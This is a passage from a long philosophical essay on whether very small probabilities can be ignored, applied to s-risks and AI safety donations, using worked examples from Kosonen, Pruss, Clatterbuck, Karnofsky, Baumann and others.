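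However, it doesn't stop Shivani's gift from being ignored. If she gave $10,000 every year for forty years, her $400,000 would lower the s-risk by 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is still 25 times smaller than one in a million. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that a single choice should be guided by the series it belongs to, and that over a series nearly everyone would prefer to maximise expected value every time. But forty gifts with a combined chance of 4 × 10⁻⁸ will almost certainly prevent nothing, so someone who discounts tiny probabilities can consider the whole series and still ignore it. To exceed one in a million, Shivani has to count what other people give.

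### What a group can do together

In Kosonen's example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of hitting it. Suppose there are a million systems, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance and a small cost to fire. If they all fire, the chance that at least one hits is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^1,000,000, or about 99.995%. But an operator with Buffon's threshold ignores a 1 in 100,000 chance, so they don't fire and save the cost. If every operator reasons this way, the asteroid almost certainly hits Earth.

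Derek Parfit called such cases Each-We Dilemmas: each person does better by a theory's standards, but together they do worse by the same standards. An expected-value maximiser can usually avoid them, because a tiny chance of saving everyone is worth a small sacrifice, but someone who ignores tiny probabilities can't appeal to that reason. Kosonen concludes that anyone who wants to discount must consider whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. For AI safety, she assumes that a billion dollars of spending has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so. By this reasoning, Shivani should not ignore her contribution, even though its own chance of making a difference is 1 in 10 billion.

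She concludes that discounting gives no good argument against caring about the far future, whether or not people should reason about what the group can do. If they should, discounting doesn't excuse them from working on large risks. If they shouldn't, discounting leads to disaster in cases like the asteroid, and is therefore implausible.

Her figure of 1 in 100,000 is above the regulators' threshold and Condorcet's, equal to Daniel Bernoulli's, and a tenth of Buffon's. It is also deliberately cautious. Replacing the 0.1% with the 2017 expert survey's median of 5% raises the reduction to 1 in 2,000, which is above Buffon's threshold too.

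For s-risks, the answer depends on how likely they are compared with extinction. If they are a tenth as likely as the catastrophes Kosonen considers, and the money reduces both risks in the same proportion, a billion dollars lowers the probability of s-risks by one in a million, which is the regulators' threshold. If they are a thousand times less likely, it lowers their probability by 1 in 100 million. A group would then need $100 billion to reach one in a million, even without diminishing returns.

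If a vast number of people each paid Pascal's mugger, the chance that any of them would get their happy days would hardly rise, because either he has magical powers or he doesn't. Work on s-risks has the same problem to some degree. If every project in a group depends on digital minds being able to suffer, the group's chance of preventing such suffering can't exceed the probability that they can, however many people join.

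### Who belongs to the group

In the s-risk example, a thousand donors who each give $10,000 raise $10 million and lower the risk by one in a million. With 999 donors, the reduction is slightly below the threshold, and with 1,001 it is slightly above. So Shivani's gift can count as sparing 10¹⁶ beings if two more strangers join and none if they don't, even though it lowers the risk by the same amount either way.

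Kosonen acknowledges a problem of this kind. She imagines a second case in which asteroids are heading for many planets, each with one weak defence system. If everybody tries, some planet will probably survive. If the people on each planet consider only their own chance, nobody will try, and no planet will survive. To avoid this, they must consider strangers in distant galaxies whom they can never affect. If they leave those strangers out, their decision is more sensible locally, but the same dilemma arises between planets. And if the group includes everyone who ever faces a small chance, its members may have almost nothing left to discount.

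Some philosophers suggest limiting the group to people who share a project, which fits donors to a common fund quite well. But a donor to a smaller fund could then ignore the chance that her gift makes a difference, while a donor who gave the same amount to a larger fund could not. It is also unclear whether the other members must actually give or only face the same choice. If 100,000 people could each give $10,000 but only Shivani does, the group gives $10,000 and won't have the effect that $1 billion would.

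A better test may be what the group would achieve by funding similar work at a realistic scale. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* counts even a $10 gift if it belongs to a worthwhile common effort, but would ignore a researcher whose work lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰ for about $4,000. Scaling up explains why the two cases are treated differently. A billion dollars spent at the researcher's rate lowers the risk by 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, compared with 10⁻⁵ for the AI safety work in Kosonen's figure. Only someone with a threshold as low as Monton's would still count the smaller reduction. Under this test, the group's size matters less than what its money buys, though someone still has to decide what scale is realistic.

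### Why a lone donor should count the others

Even if the group is clearly defined, Shivani controls only her own money. A comment on *Summary*, an online outline of Kosonen's argument, makes this point on behalf of people who care only about welfare, since they compare the results of the options they have. "Everyone gives" isn't one of Shivani's options, so it is hard to see why its probability of success should affect her choice.

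Kosonen lists several possible answers. One is that groups can have reasons to act, which give their members reasons to do their part. Another is the philosopher Julia Nefsky's view that a person can help bring about a result without making a difference to it. A vote for the better candidate can help if the result is still open, the result depends on whether enough people vote for that candidate, and nobody knows whether enough will. Nefsky's conditions fit the project that needs a full billion dollars, since the gifts add up. They fit the asteroid less well, because each shot hits or misses on its own, and Kosonen doubts that Nefsky would apply the idea there. Under either answer, Shivani must still decide how much a reason to join in weighs against 2.5 lives that she could certainly save.

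Rule consequentialists instead hold that people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. A rule of ignoring s-risks would do badly if everybody accepted it. But Shivani doesn't choose what everybody accepts, as the comment also says, and if she alone followed an ideal rule, the result could be worse than if she bought nets.

Evidential decision theory avoids that objection. Under this theory, people should choose the act that gives them the best expectations about how things will turn out, including what the act indicates about people who think like them. Suppose 100,000 possible donors resemble Shivani, and her decision to give is evidence that makes each of them one percentage point more likely to give. On average, that adds a thousand gifts, which lower the probability of the s-risk by one in a million. If her decision makes each of them only 0.01 percentage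 points more likely to give, it adds ten gifts, and the reduction is about 10⁻⁸. The comment's author finds evidential decision theory plausible, but doubts that such correlations are strong enough to matter unless we count similar people across an enormous multiverse.

None of this gives Shivani a clear reason to count the group if she cares only about consequences and can infer little about other people's choices from her own. The asteroid example shows that a community of people who ignore small differences would fare badly. She can agree and conclude that the community needs a better way to coordinate, such as a tax, or that her threshold was too high.

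### A donor, a laboratory and a government

A donor who adopts the regulators' threshold for difference-making can ignore the s-risk in the example unless she has more than $10 million to give or has a good reason to count other donors. If she adopts Monton's threshold, she can't ignore it. She might also pass the regulators' threshold by persuading others, since a 1% chance of getting them to spend a billion dollars that nobody would otherwise spend lowers the risk by 10⁻⁶, a hundred times as much as giving $100,000 herself.

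A laboratory that develops powerful AI is in a different position, because it might cause the s-risk itself. Kokotajlo's central estimate for an AI with reversed values was 1 in 30,000. If that were the risk from one laboratory, a check that caught half of such errors would lower it by 1 in 60,000, which is above every threshold in the table except Buffon's. The seat-belt reply applies directly here, because the laboratory decides on all of its training runs. It might put the risk from a single run at 1 in 2 million and ignore it, but 200 such runs would carry a combined risk of about 1 in 10,000.

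The laboratory might answer that a rival would build the same system anyway. If a rival would cause the same catastrophe nine times out of ten, holding back lowers the risk by only 1 in 300,000, which Daniel Bernoulli and Condorcet would ignore. Every laboratory could give this answer, and they would be in the same position as the asteroid's operators. Adler's analysis suggests that a regulator can measure how likely a source is to cause a person's death, rather than how much it changes the person's chance of dying. By that measure, the laboratory's figure stays at 1 in 30,000 whatever its rivals do.

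The no-difference argument applies least to governments. A government can spend the billion dollars itself and lower the s-risk by 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times the regulators' threshold, though only equal to the one in ten thousand that Buffon treated as zero. It can also make rules for every laboratory in the country, so it doesn't have to guess how many will cooperate. Because the government controls the whole budget, just as a driver controls every mile of a journey, it should compare the threshold with the effect of spending the full billion. If officials instead divided the budget into 100,000 grants of $10,000, they could reject every grant because each would lower the risk by only one in a billion.

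## How much of the expected suffering remains after the cut

A government that lowers the probability of an s-risk by 10⁻⁴ exceeds most of the proposed thresholds, but it still needs to know how much suffering that reduction prevents. For someone who ignores small probabilities, the answer depends on the discounting rule. A rule may include an s-risk because some version of it is fairly likely, yet exclude the rare versions that account for nearly all of the expected suffering.

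### Ignoring outcomes one at a time

Under naive discounting, as Kosonen defines it, the agent first assumes that one of the outcomes with a probability at or above the threshold will occur. If the outcomes below the threshold have a total probability of *q*, she divides each remaining probability by 1 − *q* so that they add up to one again. She then picks the option with the highest expected utility.

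Suppose an s-risk has a probability of one in a thousand and could have any of ten causes and begin in any of 200 years, with every combination equally likely. If a forecaster lists every combination, the risk becomes 2,000 scenarios with a probability of 0.001 / 2,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ each. An agent who ignores probabilities below one in a million would ignore all of them and so treat the s-risk as impossible. If the forecaster lists only the ten causes, each has a probability of one in 10,000, and the agent would ignore none of them.

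*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) calls this way of ignoring possibilities "inescapably partition-sensitive", since people's choices will depend on how someone describes the world to them. Once they exclude a possibility, they also stop caring how unlikely or bad it is, so the agent in the s-risk example would see no reason to prefer a thousand victims to 10²⁵.

A natural fix is to treat two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. Outcomes that differ only in their starting year then count as one, unless the year affects how bad they are. But s-risks also differ in the number of victims, and a future with one fewer victim is slightly better, so this principle can divide an s-risk into even more outcomes than the forecaster did. Extinction can be divided in the same way, since dying out a day later is slightly better. Kosonen calls it absurd to ignore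 a high total risk on those grounds.

The agent could instead lower her threshold until some outcomes have probabilities above it. This would work in most real cases, but not in Kosonen's example of a dart thrown at a board where every point gives a different utility. The chance of hitting any exact point may be zero, so no threshold above zero is low enough.

Even when everyone agrees on the list of outcomes, naive discounting can lead an agent to choose the worse option. In another of Kosonen's examples, a machine draws a number from 1 to 100, and the agent ignores outcomes with a probability below 3%. Option A pays $10 on the numbers 1 to 50 and $100 on 51. Option B pays the same except on 50, where it pays $100 instead of $10. The $100 prize has a probability of 1% under A and 2% under B, so the agent ignores it in both cases. After the remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to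 1, A is worth 0.50 / 0.99 × $10 = $5.05 and B is worth 0.49 / 0.98 × $10 = $5, so the agent chooses A.

### Cutting or capping the tails

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) formulates tail discounting, which avoids both problems. An outcome is in the left tail if the probability of getting it or a worse one is at most the threshold, and in the right tail if the probability of getting it or a better one is at most the threshold. The agent compares options by their remaining outcomes, which Beckstead and Thomas call normal, and uses the tails only to break ties.

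Kosonen's version removes probability equal to the threshold from each end, taking only part of an outcome's probability if necessary. With a threshold of 3%, it removes a total of 6% and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.94. Options A and B are then both worth 0.48 / 0.94 × $10, or about $5.11, and B wins the tie because it has the higher expected value without discounting.

Suppose the 2,000 scenarios in the s-risk example are worse than every other possible outcome. The two worst have a combined probability of one in a million, so tail discounting removes only those two, and the probability of the s-risk falls from 0.001 to 0.000999. If the forecaster splits every scenario into a thousand equally bad parts, the rule removes 2,000 of the two million parts, and the probability of the s-risk is still 0.000999.

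Tail discounting ranks futures by their overall value, so the two senses of "s-risk" matter again. A future worse than extinction ranks near the bottom. But for someone who thinks happiness can outweigh suffering, a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones ranks near the top. If that future is improbable enough, tail discounting cuts it from the good end of the ranking, which also removes the 10²⁵ unhappy lives from the calculation.

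Pruss keeps the extreme outcomes but limits how much they count. For a threshold ε, Pruss finds the lowest value *T* that the outcome has at most an ε/2 chance of exceeding, and the highest value *t* that it has at most an ε/2 chance of falling below. Any outcome better than *T* then counts as *T*, and any outcome worse than *t* as *t*. An s-risk worse than *t* still counts as a disaster, but only one as bad as *t*.

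This cap is close to the original idea of treating small probabilities as zero. One way to calculate expected suffering is to take each unit of suffering in turn, find the chance that the total reaches at least that unit, and add up these chances. If the agent rounds every chance below the threshold down to zero, the sum stops where the chances become too small, as if suffering were capped at that level. Pruss (2022), in *More on discounting small probabilities*, proves that the two methods give the same results, provided that the agent also rounds probabilities very close to one up to one. A rounding threshold of ε matches a cap with a threshold of 2ε, because the cap divides its threshold between the two ends of the distribution. The calculations below apply the full threshold at each end.

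Pruss also suggests applying the cap to whole policies instead of single choices, just as a driver should consider the risk of a lifetime of journeys rather than of a single mile.

### Why extinction survives the cut

Kosonen uses tail discounting to answer what she calls the Low Risks Argument, the claim that existential catastrophes are so improbable that we should plan as if they won't happen. Part of her answer is that the probabilities are not that low. She cites Ord's estimate of one in six and the astronomer Martin Rees, who put the odds that present civilisation on Earth survives this century at no better than fifty-fifty.

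The rest of her answer works even if extinction is extremely unlikely. Suppose extinction has a probability of one in ten million, there is a 1% chance of a future worse than extinction, and every other future is better. With a threshold of one in a million, naive discounting ignores extinction. But the chance of extinction or something worse is just over 1%, and the chance of extinction or something better is about 99%. Both are above the threshold, so extinction is in neither tail and tail discounting keeps it. Kosonen thinks both chances are large enough in reality too. Human and animal suffering might already make the world bad on the whole and continue to do so, while technology might make the future very good.

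The same argument keeps some milder s-risks from being ignored, but not the worst ones, because no outcomes are worse than those. Anyone who accepts Kosonen's reply already accepts that futures worse than extinction have a non-negligible total probability. Tail discounting removes only the worst of these futures, until their combined probability reaches the threshold. However, the reply doesn't show that any of the remaining futures contain astronomical suffering, since a world that stays slightly bad for a few centuries would also count as worse than extinction.

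Kosonen also considers whether most of the value of preventing extinction comes from very good but unlikely futures. If space settlement and digital minds are so unlikely that the rule excludes them, there may be too few future people to justify spending $10,000 on AI safety instead of bed nets. She calculates that AI safety does better than bed nets only if there are more than 25 billion expected future lives. If humanity stays on Earth for another 87,000 years, with 11 billion people living 80 years each, there will be about 12 trillion. AI safety would therefore still do better by a wide margin, though by her figures asteroid detection would not.

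The expected suffering from s-risks falls more if we ignore the possibility of space settlement and digital minds. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, points out that even a future confined to Earth could contain vast numbers of sentient beings. But the number of land animals killed for meat over 87,000 years at the 2020 rate would be less than a billionth of 10²⁵. Kosonen thinks it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that neither space settlement nor digital minds will happen, since no known law of physics rules them out. If she is right, the larger s-risks can't be dismissed on the grounds that both are too unlikely, but their most extreme versions might still be improbable enough to ignore.

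### A risk that passes and loses its weight

The Center for Reducing Suffering's argument from many routes is about s-risks as a category, but a category can pass the threshold because of its mildest members. Suppose an s-risk has three possible outcomes: one unit of suffering with probability 10⁻³, a thousand units with probability 10⁻⁵, and a billion units with probability 10⁻⁸. At most one of these can happen, and if none does, there is no suffering. The unit can be any amount large enough to count as astronomical.

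| Suffering if it happens | Probability | Expected suffering | Expected suffering after capping at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10⁻³ | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 units | 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000,000 units | 10⁻⁸ | 10 | 0.00001 |
| Total | about 1 in 990 | 10.011 | about 0.011 |

The chance of more than a thousand units is 10⁻⁸, while the chance of more than one unit is just over 10⁻⁵. The cap is therefore a thousand units, so the billion-unit outcome counts for a millionth of its actual suffering. The probability of the s-risk as a whole is about a thousand times the threshold, yet the cap removes 99.9% of its expected suffering. Deleting outcomes instead of capping them gives nearly the same result. Naive discounting also leaves about 0.011 units, and Kosonen's version of tail discounting leaves about 0.010.

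Buffon's threshold lowers the cap to one unit and leaves about 0.001 units of expected suffering. Monton's removes nothing, because even the billion-unit outcome has a probability 20 million times his threshold. For thresholds in between, the result depends on whether the threshold is above or below 10⁻⁸. A threshold of one in 50 million leaves 0.011 units, while one in 200 million leaves all 10.011, so a fourfold difference in the threshold changes the s-risk's remaining expected suffering by a factor of about 900.

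Beckstead and Thomas describe an extreme version of this jump. Under tail discounting, a chance just below the threshold that 10⁸⁰ people suffer for a year is no worse than a chance just above it that one person suffers for an hour. They don't consider this tenable. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) defends a decision theory that also lets people ignore some very improbable sets of outcomes, but it has no fixed threshold. How small the probability must be depends on the size of the likelier payoffs and on how uncertain the agent already is about the total value of the world.

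The cap also changes which outcome is most important to prevent. An expected-value maximiser would work on the billion-unit outcome, since preventing it removes 10 units of expected suffering and preventing the thousand-unit outcome removes 0.01. For someone who caps at one in a million, preventing the billion-unit outcome removes only 0.00001 units, while preventing the thousand-unit outcome still removes about 0.01. Someone who discounts tiny probabilities can therefore care about s-risks but disagree with an expected-value maximiser about which ones to work on.

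Adding an unrelated danger can reverse this. Suppose something else also has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a billion units of suffering. The chance of suffering on that scale is now above the threshold, so the cap rises to a billion units and the original outcome again counts for its full 10 units. Kosonen notices the same effect in Pascal's mugging. Under tail discounting, Pascal should pay if he already has a non-negligible chance of getting a reward as large as the mugger's in some other way, such as by going to heaven.

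Averaging outcomes before applying the cut can also restore the lost suffering. The three outcomes have a total probability of about 0.00101, and their average severity, if one of them happens, is 10.011 / 0.00101, or about 9,900 units. Treating them as a single outcome with that probability and severity restores all 10.011 units, because the probability is far above the threshold. Tail discounting gives the same answer however finely we split equally bad outcomes, but not if we first average outcomes of very different severity.

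### Do the worst futures dominate?

The three probabilities are made up, and they put 99.9% of the expected suffering into one very unlikely outcome. Baumann asks a similar question about real s-risks in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* He suggests that worst-case outcomes could be said to dominate if the worst 1% of futures account for more than half of all expected suffering, or if the worst 5% account for more than 80%. Another possible threshold is a Gini coefficient of at least 0.75 for suffering across possible futures. The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of income inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has everything. For global income, it is between about 0.61 and 0.68.

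Some of the evidence for dominance comes from other disasters. Deaths in wars seem to follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a given size falls slowly enough that a few huge wars can account for much of the total. Damage from natural disasters often follows a similar pattern. Most futures probably contain almost no suffering compared with what is physically possible, so the worst could be many orders of magnitude worse. People have also described specific ways extreme suffering could arise, such as threats between powerful agents.

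Baumann doubts that these arguments make future suffering a special case. The death tolls of possible wars also differ by many orders of magnitude, and people can also tell detailed stories about a third world war. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone will carry out threats on a large scale. Present-day suffering doesn't clearly have one dominant source either, since fishing and insect farming may rival factory farming. He recommends spending a significant share of resources on the worst cases and the rest on other outcomes, much as police forces spend a good deal, but not everything, on the worst crimes. In his later article, he warns that there is "a fine line" between taking expected values seriously and Pascalian reasoning. He adds that a focus on s-risks doesn't require very extreme scenarios, only plausible ones that are significantly worse in expectation than, say, wild-animal suffering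 on Earth.

### The worst 1% and the worst millionth

Even if the worst 1% of futures contain most of the expected suffering, that may not matter much to someone who ignores tiny probabilities, because a threshold of one in a million removes only a ten-thousandth of those futures. Two of the distributions that Baumann considers show how much the worst futures' share of expected suffering can vary. A lognormal distribution arises when many independent factors multiply together, and σ, its standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, measures how spread out the outcomes are. A future one standard deviation above the median contains 2.7 times as much suffering as the median future if σ = 1, and about 150 times as much if σ = 5. A Pareto distribution has an index, α, and the extremes matter more the closer α is to 1. The worst fraction *p* of futures contains a share *p*^(1 − 1/α) of the expected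 suffering.

| Model | Gini coefficient | Share in the worst 1% | Share in the worst millionth | Share below Monton's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0.52 | 9% | 0.01% | almost none |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 0.84 | 37% | 0.3% | almost none |
| Lognormal, σ = 5 | above 0.99 | 99.6% | 60% | 0.1% |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 0.83 | 66% | 28% | 4% |
| Pareto, α = 1.01 | 0.98 | 96% | 87% | 71% |

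With σ = 2, the Gini coefficient is well above 0.75, but deleting the worst millionth removes only 0.3% of the expected suffering. A person with the regulators' threshold and an expected-value maximiser would then agree about almost everything. With α = 1.1, the Gini coefficient is about the same, but the same cut removes 28%. With α = 1.01, even Monton's threshold removes most of the expected suffering. This result is partly an artefact, because a Pareto distribution has no upper limit, while the number of beings who could suffer is finite.

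Capping extreme outcomes removes somewhat less of the expected suffering than deleting them, but the difference is small when the extremes contribute this much of the total. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) compares the part of the expected payoff that comes from outcomes above some level with that level multiplied by the chance of exceeding it. A cap at that level replaces the first quantity with the second. The two are close only when the distribution has thin tails, meaning that much larger payoffs are far less likely than the level itself. In the three-outcome example, the cap reduces 10 units to 0.00001.

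Baumann finds a lognormal distribution plausible for future suffering, which depends on factors such as how far powerful agents cooperate and what they value. He doesn't give a value for σ, but doubts that expected suffering differs between possible states of the world by more than about six orders of magnitude. If that range covers three standard deviations on either side of the median, σ is about 2.3 and the worst millionth of outcomes accounts for 0.7% of the expected suffering. If it covers only two, σ is about 3.5 and the share is 10%. Someone who ignores the worst millionth would therefore still count at least 90% of the expected suffering.

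These figures are already averages. For each state of the world, Baumann takes the suffering we would expect given our uncertainty about things like the size of the universe or whether we live in a simulation. That makes sense for choosing what to work on, but a moderate average can hide a billion-unit outcome. Discounting rules apply to individual possible outcomes, where Baumann thinks extremes are more likely to dominate. So his moderate conclusion doesn't show that these rules would remove little of the expected suffering.

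If improbable extremes account for most of the expected suffering, the threshold largely determines how much s-risks matter. It may still have little effect on what people do because, as Baumann notes, there may be no way to prevent the worst cases. Suppose that nobody can change the chance of the billion-unit outcome, but a treaty would halve the chances of the other two. The treaty would prevent 0.0005 + 0.005 = 0.0055 units of expected suffering. An expected-value maximiser and someone who sets the threshold at one in a million would both calculate the same figure, even though their estimates of the total expected suffering differ by a factor of about 900.

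## Ignoring a risk because the evidence for it is weak

All these rules take the probabilities as given, but the stated estimates for s-risks are guesses. Some people think a risk can be ignored because the evidence for it is weak, rather than because its probability is small. They might ignore a 1 in 1,000 s-risk that rests on speculation, yet act on the 1 in 150 million chance of a large asteroid collision, which astronomers have worked out from observations.

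### Evidence too coarse to fix a probability

In Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, Hayley Clatterbuck compares two casinos. At a well-run one, a roulette wheel has an 18 in 38 chance of landing on red, or about 47%, and a gambler can know this. At an unfamiliar one, she might think it equally likely that the wheel is fair or that it always lands on black. Her credence in red is then about 24%, although neither kind of wheel has that chance of landing on red. Clatterbuck's epistemic defence covers only small credences that come from not knowing what the world is like, whereas a decision-theoretic threshold applies even to chances that people know exactly.

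The defence relies on the resolution of the evidence, which is how far apart two probabilities must be before the evidence can distinguish them. Weather forecasters, for example, may be able to tell a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. Clatterbuck argues that when the evidence can't distinguish two probabilities, a person may treat them as equal. Someone who may treat 0.50001 as 0.5 may then also treat 0.00001 as zero.

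Monton calls such probabilities amorphous. Suppose a mugger promises a billion dollars tomorrow for a wallet that holds one dollar, and the victim thinks the chance he will keep his promise is 1 in a billion. If she refuses, a second mugger might turn up and offer two billion. She should save her wallet for him if the chance of that is above 1 in 2 billion, but her evidence might support any probability from zero to 1 in 900 million. Nobody can think through all such remote possibilities, so Monton would set their probabilities to zero.

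This approach gives no single threshold for ignoring a risk. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* suggests that people can reason fairly well about chances of 1 in 100 and even 1 in 10,000, but mostly confuse themselves at around 1 in a billion. Kokotajlo's estimate of 1 in 30,000 for an AI with reversed values falls between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a billion. The limit also depends on the subject. A lottery company can state a 1 in a billion chance exactly, while our evidence about future technology may be too coarse to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from zero. If it is, Clatterbuck's argument would let someone ignore an s-risk with a 1 in 1,000 chance.

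Clatterbuck thinks the epistemic defence handles four objections better than an ordinary threshold does. Two concern arbitrariness: nobody can justify one threshold over another, and it is odd for the principles of rational choice to change at any threshold. Someone might prefer a missile with a 50% chance of stopping an asteroid to one with a 49% chance, and a 1 in 100,000 chance to a 1 in 200,000 chance, yet stop caring about such differences below the threshold. On the epistemic view, the quality of the evidence sets the threshold. The principles stay the same, but people can no longer follow them once they can't tell the probabilities apart. She admits that some arbitrariness remains, because someone has to decide how much uncertainty is enough to ignore a risk.

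Another objection is that rounding down makes it impossible to choose between options below the threshold. A person choosing between two free missile launchers, one with a one-in-a-billion chance of success and the other with half that chance, has no reason to take the better one if she rounds both chances to zero. Clatterbuck replies that treating a probability as zero can be a working assumption, like ignoring friction in a physics problem. The person can drop the assumption when she needs to compare two small probabilities and has evidence about which is larger.

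The remaining objection, that rounding down ignores important outcomes, is the most serious for s-risks. Suppose the evidence supports only the conclusion that a missile's chance of stopping the asteroid is between zero and 1 in 900 million. Clatterbuck considers this the hardest case for her view. She answers with the philosopher Sarah Moss's idea that someone whose evidence supports a range of credences may act on any of them, and may choose for practical reasons. Wasting a missile is much less bad than losing the Earth, so the decision-maker should choose a credence from the upper end of the range. But if terrorists might also steal the missile and use it to steer the asteroid towards Earth, mistakes in either direction are dangerous, and rounding down becomes more reasonable.

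Laws against cruelty to digital minds are like the missile that nobody can steal. Research on giving AI human values is more like the missile that terrorists could misuse, because it could backfire. Clatterbuck's reasoning therefore makes it easier to justify ignoring a possible benefit of that research than ignoring s-risks altogether.

Her defence may also permit too much. Moss's idea lets people act on a credence of zero if zero is within the range that their evidence supports. But a deterministic theory, on which the present state of the world fixes everything that follows, gives zero probability to whatever won't happen. Anyone who takes such theories seriously could then ignore almost any risk. Clatterbuck raises this problem without settling it. Determinism aside, zero is still a serious possibility for some s-risks involving digital minds, because such minds may be incapable of suffering.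 A credence of zero is much harder to defend for the risk of animal farming on other planets.

### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that weak evidence should change the estimate itself. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he points out that a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is a better choice than one with three reviews averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate handles the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer at the site's average rating, which was then 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews would score (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 = 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would score 4.70.

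Karnofsky treats the value of an action the same way. Before looking at any estimate, he assumes that the values of actions follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If someone estimates that an action is worth X, and the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of *s*, the adjusted value is X / (1 + *s*²). An estimate of 10 becomes 5 if *s* is 1, and about 0.1 if *s* is 10.

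In Pascal's mugging, the error is about as large as the claimed value, X, so the adjusted value is X / (1 + X²), or roughly 1/X when X is large. The offer is therefore worth less as the mugger promises more. Karnofsky compares this with the common argument that an action is worth taking even if the case for it is 99.99% likely to be wrong. If the claimed value is a million, the action is worth 100 by that argument and about one millionth by Karnofsky's formula.

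The adjustment applies to the value of an action, so it doesn't have to lower the probability of an s-risk. Shivani's $10,000 gift would spare 10¹⁶ beings in expectation, and Karnofsky's formula could reduce that figure to almost nothing without changing the s-risk's probability of one in a thousand.

But this result depends largely on the normal distribution, which gives an action only about a 1 in 10²³ chance of being worth more than 10. That practically rules out extraordinary actions before anyone looks at the evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord replied to Karnofsky that neither a normal nor a log-normal prior is right for Pascal's mugging. Even if we keep the normal shape, the width matters a great deal. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 shrinks to 0.001 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, to about 10 if it is 100, and to 500 if it is 1,000. Karnofsky says he can't usefully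 state the right prior for charities, and he relies partly on intuition.

His advice to look for several unrelated arguments is easier to apply. If four independent estimates each give a value of 10 with an error of 10, averaging them halves the error to 5 and raises the adjusted value from 0.1 to about 0.4. The few people who have estimated s-risks reason from similar scenarios, so their errors are probably not independent. More estimates from them would therefore help less than new evidence.

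### When a small probability is Pascalian

The philosopher Richard Chappell used Karnofsky's argument in a comment on the online essay *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*. He proposed that a small probability is Pascalian only if it is ridiculously tiny and lacks robust support. If good statistical models gave a new asteroid-tracking programme a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, he would use that number as it stands in an expected-value calculation. The mugger's probability is different because it is more or less made up and could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

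By this standard, a one-in-a-thousand s-risk isn't Pascalian, however poor the evidence, because the probability isn't small enough. The one-in-a-billion effect of Shivani's gift is harder to classify. Her share of the money is easy to calculate, but the probability of the s-risk and how much of it the money would remove are both guesses.

The essay's author agreed that the quality of evidence matters, but preferred to account for it by adjusting the probability. Someone who finds an estimate outlandish can reduce it, by orders of magnitude if necessary, and then take the result at face value. Dividing Kokotajlo's figure by 100 gives 1 in 3 million, which is low enough for a regulator to ignore but too high for Monton to. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* finds this approach unsatisfactory because it treats two adjusted probabilities of 50% alike even if the reasoning behind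 one is much shakier.

### Why doubt alone does not make a probability tiny

People can also reduce an estimate too much because the evidence is poor. Suppose someone has read two forecasts of an s-risk, 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion, and thinks they are equally likely to be right. By the same calculation that gave the gambler 24% for red, her credence should be 0.5 × 10⁻² + 0.5 × 10⁻⁹, or about 1 in 200, nearly all of which comes from the higher forecast.

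If she faced 400 separate cases like this, the higher forecast would be right in about 200 of them, and about two of those would end in disaster, so the overall chance is again about 1 in 200. Averaging the exponents instead would give about 1 in 300,000, which is far too low. To have a credence below one in a million, she would have to give the higher forecast a weight of less than about 1 in 10,000, which means being more than 99.99% sure that the lower forecast was right.

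Chappell argues in *Rule high stakes in, not out* that if one credible model implies enormous stakes, even a 1% credence in it makes the expected stakes high, unless an equally credible possibility cancels it out. He cites Ord and colleagues, who pointed out that when an argument gives a catastrophe a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is flawed may be much larger. Suppose an argument puts the probability of an s-risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the probability would be 1 in 100. The overall probability is then about 1 in 100,000.

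Chappell thinks extremely low credences are sometimes reasonable, and he assigns one to the claims of Pascalian muggers. The argument also doesn't work when every serious forecast is low, because averaging one in a billion with one in a trillion can't produce a number above one in a billion.

#### Where the higher figure comes from

The calculation is only as reliable as the forecast of 1 in 100. The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes arguments of this form in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). His main target is the claim that humanity faces a high risk of extinction now but will soon be safe for a very long time. He thinks defenders of such claims often assign them a modest probability, such as 1%, without giving new evidence, and then rely on the huge stakes to support their conclusion.

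Thorstad argues that strong claims about the future start with tiny probabilities and need arguments to raise them. At most a hundred incompatible futures can have a probability of 1% each, and people can describe countless such futures, so nearly all of them must be much less likely. One of his examples is a future in which a dictator named Carol tortures all living beings for a very long time, which would be an s-risk. In another, everyone is tied up and made to listen to endless Christmas carols, and he would readily give that a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

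This is a good reply to someone who picked 1 in 100 only to be cautious. If the higher forecast should have been 1 in 100 million, the average falls to about 1 in 180 million. But Carol's tyranny is so unlikely partly because the description names her. If a torturing dictator had a one-in-a-million chance of taking over, and one person in 10,000 were called Carol, the chance of a torturing dictator called Carol would be 1 in 10 billion, but the danger from dictators would still be one in a million. A broad s-risk with a familiar mechanism could start with a much higher probability than a detailed story.

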